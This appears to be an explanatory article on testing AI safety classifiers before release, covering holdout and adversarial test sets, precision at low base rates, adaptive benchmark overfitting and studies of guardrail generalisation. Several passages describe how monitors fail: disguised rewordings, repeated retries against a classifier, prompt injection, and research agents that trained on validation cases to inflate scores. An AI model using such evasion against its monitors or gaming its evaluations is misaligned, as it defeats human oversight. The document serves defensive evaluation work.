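# Holdout and adversarial test sets as release criteria for AI safety classifiers, and the problem of benchmark overfitting

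## What is a safety classifier, and what does it mean to make its release depend on a test?

A safety classifier, or guardrail model, is a model that screens what goes into and out of an AI system's main model, the one that answers questions or carries out tasks. It labels a user's request, the main model's reply or an action that an AI agent is about to take as allowed or blocked. Every such classifier wrongly allows some items and wrongly blocks others, so a developer needs a way to decide whether a given one is good enough to release.

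One way to decide whether to release a classifier is to test the finished version on labelled cases that played no part in building it. The developer releases it only if it reaches a result they wrote down in advance, which is called a release criterion. Published test sets are the easiest to use for this, but they are also the most likely to mislead the developer. Anyone can train a classifier on them, and its score can then rise without a matching improvement on the requests that real users send. This is called benchmark overfitting, and it is the main reason to keep some test cases hidden.

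### Where the classifier sits

A classifier can check each request before it reaches the main model, and another can check the reply before it reaches the user. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced with the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives a practical reason for each. Blocking a request early avoids running the main model, and checking the reply catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent.

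Some replies look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic addressed this with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the reply in the context of that prompt, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time, while the main model is still writing.

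An agent takes actions as well as writing text, so its classifier has to judge actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Before the agent runs a shell command or fetches a web page, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorised this step. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The judgment is often about consent. The same command to delete a remote branch is fine if the user asked for it, but a serious error if the user said "clean up old branches" and meant the local ones.

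The cheapest kind of classifier is a probe, a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the internal numbers that the model computes anyway while it processes a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks did about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

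### From a score to a block

Most classifiers produce a score before a verdict. A simple probe adds up the activations with learned weights and maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A language model acting as a guard answers in words, but *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for one local language setting, gets a score from the probability that the guard assigns to the first token of its answer. The developer then picks an operating threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it.

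Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes, points out that similar language can describe deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised incident response. Harmful and harmless requests can therefore overlap in score, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests can also block more harmless ones.

Some classifiers leave little room to trade recall against false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons in text before it answers and found that 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1, which left almost no range in which to set a threshold. When its false alarms had to stay within 1% of benign cases, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

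Many deployed systems are cascades, with more than one threshold. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe scores each request. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

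The way labels are counted can also act as a threshold. Qwen Guard, an open model from Alibaba, sorts content into safe, unsafe and controversial, and whoever deploys it has to decide how to treat controversial content. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open guard models and counted "controversial" as unsafe. Qwen Guard caught 83.97% of the unsafe cases and ranked first. If "controversial" had counted as safe, the model would have caught 46.75% and ranked tenth, with the same weights and outputs.

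### Error rates, and what happens when harm is rare

Four quantities describe a classifier at a given threshold:

- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it lets through.
- Recall is the share of harmful cases that it blocks, so recall is one minus the miss rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it blocks.
- Precision is the share of its blocks that are correct.

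Precision behaves differently from the rest, because it depends on how common harm is. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. It catches 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5. It also blocks 0.5% of the 999,900 benign requests, which is about 5,000. Of roughly 5,095 blocks, 95 are correct, a precision of 1.9%. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *π* for the share of requests that are harmful:

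$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

When *π* is one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For even half of its blocks to be correct, this classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, roughly one-fiftieth of its current rate.

People tend to overlook this, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Because base rates differ, a precision figure from a test set does not carry over to live traffic. In the test that Harsh and colleagues ran, 54.7% of the cases were unsafe, and Qwen Guard's precision was 68.79%. Their counts imply that it flagged about 46% of the safe cases. If it flagged safe and unsafe requests at the same rates in traffic where one request in ten thousand was harmful, about one in 5,500 of its blocks would be correct. That estimate is too harsh on the model, though, because all the safe test cases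 came from one collection of text with toxicity scores, and about four in five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, just under the line at which a case counted as unsafe. Most ordinary traffic is far below that line.

Precision depends on how common harmful cases are, so *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, recalculates it assuming that 8% of cases are harmful and reports it next to the miss rate. A release criterion can more simply use the miss rate and the false positive rate, since neither changes when harmful requests become rarer.

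The false alarm rate and the miss rate both depend on the kind of case in the test, so a figure such as "a 5% miss rate" means little unless the reader knows which test set was used. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.71% of "hard negatives", which are benign security questions that resemble attacks. At the same threshold, it missed 2.41% of requests that used known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a safeguard) and 42.46% of requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise them.

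Developers also appear to disagree about which error is worse. Harsh and colleagues treat recall as the most important measure. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted error in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate. But those weights apply to rates, and a percentage point of each represents a very different number of requests. In the example above, one point of false positives is about 10,000 blocked requests, and one point of misses is a single request. The weighting therefore still treats one miss as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The Youden index, a standard method that picks the threshold with the highest sum of recall and the share of benign cases correctly allowed, treats one miss as about as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

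How much harm a false alarm does depends on the product. When the auto mode classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually just has to try another route, but a person whose legitimate question is refused may leave. Artificial Analysis suggests favoring recall for clinical tools and child safety, and fewer false alarms for consumer chat.

### Who may see which cases

A developer needs labelled cases for several purposes, including improving a classifier and testing it. Cases used to improve the classifier are no longer a fair test of it, because developers who revise it after looking at the results start to fit it to those particular cases.

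| Set | What it holds | Who may see it | When it comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Labelled cases from which the classifier learns its parameters | The developers | During training |
| Development set | Labelled cases for comparing versions and choosing the threshold | The developers, as often as they like | Throughout development |
| Holdout set | Labelled cases with no role in training, tuning or threshold choice | Whoever runs the test; the developers get at most the result | After the developers finish a candidate |
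| Adversarial set | Cases that people or programs wrote or searched for in order to make the classifier err | The developers, or only the testers if it also serves as a holdout | During development or at the final test |
| Regression set | Past failures that must stay fixed | The developers | Before each new version ships |
| Public benchmark | Published cases | Anyone | At any time |

Machine-learning papers often call the development set a validation set, as does the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "validation data" is for tuning, and "testing data" is for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's performance before it goes on the market.

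A test set can be both "adversarial", which describes how its cases were made, and "holdout", which describes who has access to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old version had missed.

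The new version also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught, which is a fair number because the old version caught most attacks. Anthropic puts the old miss rate at 12% over the shared and hidden attacks together. If the rate was similar on the hidden attacks alone, the fix cut it by about six percentage points but added back nearly two. A regression set is meant to expose such losses, but it can do so only for the cases someone thought to include. The overall miss rate fell to 7%, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen and worked on, so the hidden set alone is better evidence.

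Anthropic measured its auto mode classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and found that the full system missed 17% of them. It calls these actions a test set, but it had also used them to adjust the classifier's first stage and compare alternative designs. That use makes them a development set by the definitions above. If it biased the 17% figure, the true miss rate is probably higher.

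### The form of a release criterion

In its general form a release criterion is a pair of inequalities. Let *t* be the operating threshold, *H* a holdout set of harmful cases and *B* a holdout set of benign ones. The developer ships the classifier only if

$$\text{miss rate}(t, H) \le m \quad\text{and}\quad \text{false positive rate}(t, B) \le f$$

where the developer fixed the ceilings *m* and *f*, and the threshold *t*, before the test.

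A release test needs both inequalities, because a classifier can get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false positive rate of zero by blocking nothing. The two open detectors that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) ran on a varied collection of prompts came close to these extremes. ProtectAI's detector blocked only 4.2% of benign prompts but caught 0% of the directly harmful requests. Deepset's caught 99.8% of the attacks but blocked 82.4% of the benign prompts. Both were built to detect prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads), so the harmful requests were outside ProtectAI's specialty, but a buyer who saw only the better of each detector's two rates would not have known about its weakness.

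Both inequalities also have to hold for the same configuration. Auto mode has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The two stages together missed 17% of the dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Under a hypothetical criterion of at most 10% misses and at most 1% false positives, neither configuration should ship, because the first stage alone has too many false positives and the full system has too many misses. The 6.6% and 0.4% figures would meet the criterion together, but no single configuration achieved both.

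The threshold has to be set before the test, because a developer who chooses it afterwards can always pass half of the test. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses, as its cautious setting, the lowest score that any known harmful case received. Even a bad classifier will then catch all of those cases, with no guarantee that it will catch the next one. This is a reasonable way to set a threshold on development data, but on the holdout set it would let any classifier pass the miss-rate test. Cunningham and colleagues first set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and then had people attack it.

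A pass also applies only to the combination of main model, classifier and threshold that was tested. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze them, and replaced the underlying language model with an updated public version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in the example of a million requests would mean about 151,000 false alarms where the operator expected 10,000. AUROC, a common summary score that measures how reliably harmful cases score above benign ones without reference to a threshold, barely changed, moving by at most 0.0058 in any comparison. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target, but checking the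 miss rate at the new threshold requires labeled harmful cases, so the operator has to go back to the test set.

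## Why does a test set lose its value once developers tune against it?

If developers score successive versions of a classifier on the same test set and keep the best one, they end up with a classifier that fits those cases better than it fits real traffic. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to tuning, and it helps to separate the causes first because they need different fixes.

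### Four causes of a score that is too high

Developers can adaptively overfit to a test set without training on its cases or even reading them, because each score influences what they try next. As they repeatedly choose which changes to keep, some of the gains they keep are due to luck on that one set.

Contamination means that the training data contains test cases or near copies of them. This can happen by accident with a public benchmark, because people repost and reword published prompts, and others then collect them for training.

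A dataset shortcut is a cue that reveals which dataset a case came from. Among the collections in *When Benchmarks Lie*, the 520 prompts in AdvBench and the 400 in HarmBench are all harmful, while the 1,000 in SoftAge are all benign. A classifier could label all 1,920 correctly by recognising SoftAge's writing style, without having learned anything about harm.

Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the test cases and the cases the classifier handles later. When it occurs, the score may be accurate for the kind of case in the test and still predict performance on the later cases poorly.

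In their pure forms, the four causes give different answers to four checks:

| Cause | Does the first version ever scored do worse on fresh cases from the same source? | Does the latest version? | Can the classifier tell harmful from benign within a single collection? | Does it do worse still on a new kind of case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contamination | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
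| Dataset shortcut | No | No | No | Yes |
| Distribution shift | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Contamination inflates the first score because the classifier learned the test cases in training. Adaptive overfitting starts at zero and grows as developers score more versions. Fresh cases from the same source expose both problems, but they don't expose a shortcut because they carry the same cue as the old cases. Leave-one-dataset-out testing exposes shortcuts by training the classifier on all the collections but one and testing it on the one left out. However, a lower score on that test could also reflect distribution shift, because the omitted collection probably differs in kind as well. Developers can distinguish shortcuts from distribution shift by testing within a single collection that has both harmful and benign cases.

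Real classifiers can have several of these problems at once, and the checks are harder to run than the table suggests. Getting fresh cases "from the same source" was very difficult even for photographs.

### Picking the best of 200

Adaptive overfitting has a simple core, which is that the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose a team trains 200 candidate classifiers, each with a true recall of 90%, and tests them all on the same 500 attacks. The standard error of each measured recall is

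$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. The largest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate is expected to score near 93.7%. The team would then report a miss rate of 6.3% for a classifier that really misses 10% of attacks. Nearly 60% more attacks would get through than the report implied.

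A release criterion suffers in the same way. Suppose the bar is 93%, or 465 of the 500 attacks. One candidate with a true recall of 90% passes about once in 80 tries, which makes the bar look strict. But the chance that at least one of the 200 passes is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{79}{80}\right)^{200} \approx 0.92$$

The team hasn't cheated, or even used one score to design the next candidate. If the team tested the winner on 500 new attacks, the winner's expected score would still be 90%, and its chance of passing would be about one in 80.

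This calculation assumes that each candidate's luck is independent, which is rarely true. Candidates from one team usually share training data and a base model, so they tend to miss the same attacks. If the correlation between any two candidates' scores were 0.75, only half of the standard error would vary from candidate to candidate. The best candidate's expected score would then be about 91.8%, and the chance that any candidate cleared the 93% bar would fall to roughly one in six. If all 200 made identical errors, that chance would be one in 80, the same as for a single candidate. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes such correlation as one reason why machine-learning benchmarks have remained more reliable than expected. Correlation doesn't reduce the error that arises if the 500 attacks happen to be easy for every candidate, but that error would exist even without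 selection.

The example also assumes that the candidates are all equally good, which is when selection adds the most bias. If one candidate is clearly better than the rest, it will usually win on any reasonable test set, and picking it adds little bias.

### How a score gives away the labels

The team in the example could have trained all 200 candidates before scoring any of them. For candidates fixed in advance like this, a general guarantee exists, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take as their starting point. With *k* candidates and *n* test cases drawn at random, the chance that any candidate's score is off by more than *ε* is at most

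$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of *n* independent draws can stray from its expected value. The factor *k* comes from the union bound, which adds up the candidates' separate chances of a bad error. Setting the whole expression equal to a tolerated failure probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

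The margin of error therefore grows with the square root of (log *k*)/*n*, so it rises very slowly as developers test more candidates. On 500 cases, at 95% confidence, it is 6.1 points for one candidate, 9.5 points for 200 and 12 points for 40,000. These margins are wider than the 3.7 points in the example because they have to cover every candidate at once, whatever its true recall. If there were no other source of error, developers could reuse a test set thousands of times with little loss of accuracy.

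Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the developers chose the classifier without any information about the test cases. Once they design the second candidate in light of the first one's score, the second candidate depends on those cases. To restore a guarantee, the union bound has to include every candidate the developers might have built after every possible sequence of scores. A score on 500 cases can take 501 values, so after ten scores there are about 10^27 possible eleventh candidates, and the guaranteed margin for the eleventh is 26 points. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows more generally that if the earlier results can be written in *b* bits, the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2^*b*. The guarantee therefore depends on how much information about the test set has reached the developers,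 and detailed scores carry a lot of it.

Blum and Hardt also showed that the overfitting this weak guarantee allows can happen in practice, even when the person submitting has no skill at the task. The person submits a random guess for every label in the test set and sees only the overall score. Each set of guesses is right half the time on average, but some sets score slightly higher by luck. The person keeps those sets and takes a majority vote among them on each case. Their small advantages add up, and after *k* submissions the vote beats 50% by an amount that grows with the square root of *k/n*, where *n* is the number of labels used for scoring. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The vote scored well above chance on those 4,000 and stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

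When developers use a holdout adaptively, the bound on its error grows with *k*, the number of models tested, instead of log *k*. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the resulting guarantee as exponentially worse in *k*, and as empty once the number of models reaches the number of test cases. Even one round of feedback can be enough to produce a misleading result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) give an example in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst could ask a long list of questions fixed in advance and use the answers to reconstruct most of the data. The analyst could then ask one final question whose answer on that data is badly wrong for the wider population.

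### What happened on ImageNet and in Kaggle competitions

All of this could happen to an unlucky or malicious developer. The 2014 paper claimed that it was already happening and cited as clear evidence the competitions on Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly submit models to a public leaderboard. The evidence since then has mostly been against that claim. Blum and Hardt themselves re-examined one Kaggle competition, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, and found that the leaderboard scores were within ordinary statistical error.

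Researchers had been comparing image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, for almost a decade, often tuning directly on the test images. In the best-known study of this question, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both collections, using the same image sources and labelling instructions, and ran the old models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

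Newer models generally lost less accuracy on the new test sets, which doesn't fit the theory that years of tuning had inflated the scores. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most feedback. An early CIFAR-10 network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

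Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and random sampling error. They rule out sampling error as the explanation because the new test sets were too large, and they attribute the drop mainly to the distribution gap. Their best evidence comes from varying how they picked the new ImageNet photographs. Paid workers had judged whether each candidate image showed the object in question. Average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set when the researchers chose the images with the most agreement among workers, and about 12 points lower when they matched the original set's level of agreement. Both sets of photographs came from the same pool and had correct labels.

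As its authors admit, the study cannot rule out that tuning caused every model's score to drop by the same number of points, because a uniform drop would not change the ranking or the slope. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first and kept hidden throughout.

Kaggle splits each competition's test data into a public part, which feeds the leaderboard, and a private part, whose scores contestants see only at the end. The split is normally random, so distribution shift can't explain a difference between the two scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores across 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found little adaptive overfitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was typically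 under one point of accuracy. Five of the 34 competitions scored on plain accuracy had larger gaps, but all five had obvious flaws. Four had very little independent test data in one or both parts, and the fifth had a split that wasn't really random.

People on Kaggle may have kept complaining about overfitting partly because they were watching ranks. When hundreds of contestants have nearly the same score, small random differences between the public and private data can reshuffle the rankings even if nobody has overfitted.

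Later studies agree that the effect exists and is usually small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings by test score with choosing them on separate validation data. On their two image tasks, choosing by test score gave no advantage in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. Averaged over all runs, the advantage was usually smaller than the variation from repeating the experiment. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of the runs it analysed.

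Blum and Hardt suggested one explanation before most of this evidence existed. Researchers mostly ignore small changes and respond only when a model clearly beats the previous best, so they take in much less information than the scores contain. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this idea on AI research agents. Agents that saw only scores, sometimes for several hundred rounds, showed no overfitting on any of eight datasets. Agents did just as well when they were told only whether the new model beat the best so far, so that single yes or no contained almost all the useful feedback.

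### Do these results carry over to classifiers that face an opponent?

Even without adversaries, the reassuring results apply only partly to release criteria, because they are mostly about rankings and a release criterion is a fixed level. The top ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones, so it would have passed an 80% bar on the first set and failed it on the second, while staying near the top of both rankings. The best CIFAR-10 model had only a small drop in accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. These studies offer some reassurance to a company choosing between two guardrails, but not much to one relying on a miss rate below a stated ceiling.

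Safety test sets are also often far smaller than the ones in these studies. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. Anthropic used a set of 52 dangerous actions both to adjust and to assess its auto mode classifier. If a classifier's true recall is 83%, its measured recall on 52 cases has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If developers tested ten equally good classifiers whose scores varied independently and picked the highest scorer, its score would be about 8 points too high on average.

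Guardrail tests also often report several numbers, such as a miss rate for each category of harm and a false positive rate. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this weakens the usual explanation for why reuse is safe. Few submissions set a new record when there is one overall score, but far more are the best at something when there are many criteria, and developers learn a little more about the hidden cases from each one. Allouah and Duchi adapted the random-guess attack to four language-model benchmarks, using random rules to decide which of two models answered each prompt. The rules were fixed before anyone looked at the benchmark, so hiding the cases would not have stopped the attack. They counted a false winner when an entry ranked first on the reused cases but not on the held-out ones. The attack produced one in 95% of trials on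 average when the leaderboard published task-by-task results for submissions that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, compared with 49% when it published only new overall records. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem.

My guess would be "not often" for developers who see only scores — but that guess depends on access.

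Bertran and colleagues also gave their agents the validation cases and told them to maximise the score by any means. In some tasks, the validation sets were smaller or mislabelled, which rewarded memorising. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Often the agents had trained on the validation cases, which is contamination by the definition above. A safety team that reads its classifier's misses and writes training examples to match them is more like these agents than like a Kaggle contestant.

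Attackers add a problem that none of these studies measured. The guarantee for a test score holds only if the classifier and the test cases are independent of each other. Tuning breaks that independence by fitting the classifier to the cases. Attackers also break it when they rewrite a blocked request until it gets through. If an attacker tries 20 rewordings against a classifier with 90% recall, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one gets through 88% of the time. Real rewordings aren't independent, which lowers that figure, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it again.

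A fresh test set of ordinary cases won't reveal this weakness. Recht and colleagues included one CIFAR-10 model that had been trained to resist deliberately altered images. Its scores fell almost exactly on the same line as the other models', so its results on the new photographs didn't show that it was harder to attack. In a safety classifier, the weakness can be large. The probe that Kramár and colleagues tested had a miss rate about 40 points higher on disguised requests than on known jailbreaks, a gap far larger than any plausible amount of adaptive overfitting in the Kaggle data.

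## How far do guardrail scores fall on cases the models have not seen?

Published tests of guardrails report much larger drops on unseen cases than the image-classifier studies did, up to 57 percentage points of accuracy. Most of these tests changed the source, style and difficulty of the cases at once, so the size of a drop isn't enough to identify its cause.

### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

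*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the largest drop. Young tested ten open guardrail models, from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others, on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and Young did not publish their templates.

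Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that some models may have been trained on the public prompts, and recommends judging guardrails by how well they generalise instead of by overall accuracy.

The public set and the new set have different shares of harmful prompts, which distorts this comparison. The sources in Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445. The smaller total fits the paper's other tables if 100 benign prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench were never in the test. In that case, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 benign prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 benign. A guardrail that allowed everything would score 38.5% on the public prompts and 6.9% on the new ones,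 so the different mix alone would lower its score by almost 32 points.

The published figures are enough to estimate each model's fall in score on harmful prompts alone, but only as a range, because Young doesn't report how many of the ten new benign prompts each model got right.

| Model | Public prompts | New prompts | Stated fall (points) | Fall on harmful prompts only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
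| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | between a rise of 6 and a fall of 3 |
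| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | between a rise of 4 and a fall of 5 |

Qwen3Guard's score still falls by this measure, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's barely does. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only about a fifth of the public harmful prompts, so its score had little room to fall.

The small gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B isn't strong evidence of quality either, since a guardrail that guessed at random would have no gap. The model caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly blocked 25.7% of the benign ones. It blocked 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so also counted as errors, but they were presumably replies that Young's software couldn't read as a verdict. In 11.1% of its replies, the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

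### Were the new prompts unfamiliar, or just harder?

Contamination is only one possible explanation for the fall in Qwen3Guard's score. Most of the public harmful prompts state their purpose openly, while the new ones present a request as ordinary business or research. Young acknowledges writing the new prompts in styles expected to succeed. The average error rate across all the models was 96.8% on prompts framed as corporate work and 76.6% on those framed as research.

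Error rates also varied widely among the public prompts, from between 8.9% and 27.8% on the categories of JailbreakBench to about 55% and 57% on the two jailbreak collections. Anyone could have trained on any of these prompts, so differences in difficulty or style can evidently produce a gap of up to 48 points between sets that are equally public.

The labels may also account for part of the fall. One of Young's printed examples of the new kind of prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guardrail could reasonably allow. Young's annotators agreed closely with one another, but Qwen3Guard's makers might not have labelled the prompts the same way.

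A cleaner experiment would vary novelty and framing separately, by putting old requests into professional language and writing new requests as bluntly as the old ones. If Qwen3Guard caught the blunt old requests but missed the blunt new ones, contamination would be the most likely explanation. If it caught both and missed everything in professional language, the problem would be framing. Young ran neither condition and says the gap could reflect distribution shift or overfitting to a style of prompt instead of memorised cases.

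### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the AI security company Zenity, rules out some of these explanations by controlling what the classifier trains on. The method, leave-one-dataset-out testing, works as follows:

1. Collect many datasets. Fomin used 18, with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Two of them pose the same task and count as one in the test, which leaves 17.
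2. Run every prompt through a language model and record its activations at the last token of the user's message.
3. Train a probe on those activations, using all the datasets but one.
4. Score the omitted dataset with that probe.
5. Repeat until every dataset has been the omitted one, then pool the scores.

Fomin compared the result with two ordinary tests. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer mixes all the prompts and divides them into five parts, then tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.996. Testing on prompts that the datasets' publishers had set aside gave 0.997, while leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912.

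The probe therefore ranked a random malicious prompt and a random benign one in the wrong order about 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time when the dataset was new to it. Across the four language models that Fomin compared in this way, the gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

The 0.997 figure matters most for a release test. The probe had never trained on those prompts, so they were a true holdout set, yet its performance on them did not drop. A developer who sets aside a random tenth of the collected data would get the same false reassurance. Memorised cases can't explain the gap either, since the probe did well on prompts it hadn't seen.

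The pooled figure hides large differences between datasets. The probe's accuracy was 97.9% on test prompts from safeguard, a mixed collection, and 96.7% when that collection was left out of training. On another mixed collection, jayavibhav, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. When AdvBench and HarmBench were left out in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Results on the same dataset also differed between language models. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, which hide instructions in tool results, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

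The test can also be too lenient, because a similar dataset may remain in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average recall on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### How much of the gap comes from shortcuts?

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so the probe could have classified many prompts by recognizing which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 options.

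To find out which cues depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes a model's activations as a long list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. Let *w_j* be the weight of feature *j* when the probe trains on everything, and *w_j*^(−*i*) its weight when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's retention is

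$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 0.5 without jayavibhav, and close to 2.0 without any other single dataset. The formula takes the worst case, so the feature's retention is 0.5/2.0, or 0.25. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) in Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

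Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Attempts to extract a password appear almost entirely in one dataset, Mosscap. A feature that correctly detects these attempts would lose much of its weight when Mosscap is missing, because few other training examples contain them. Mosscap accounts for more of Llama's shortcuts than any other dataset.

Deleting all 14 shortcut features also changed the AUC on omitted datasets by only 0.1 point, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Another reason for caution is that the gap persists where recognising a prompt's source isn't enough to classify it. On five collections that mix malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the collection was new to the probe.

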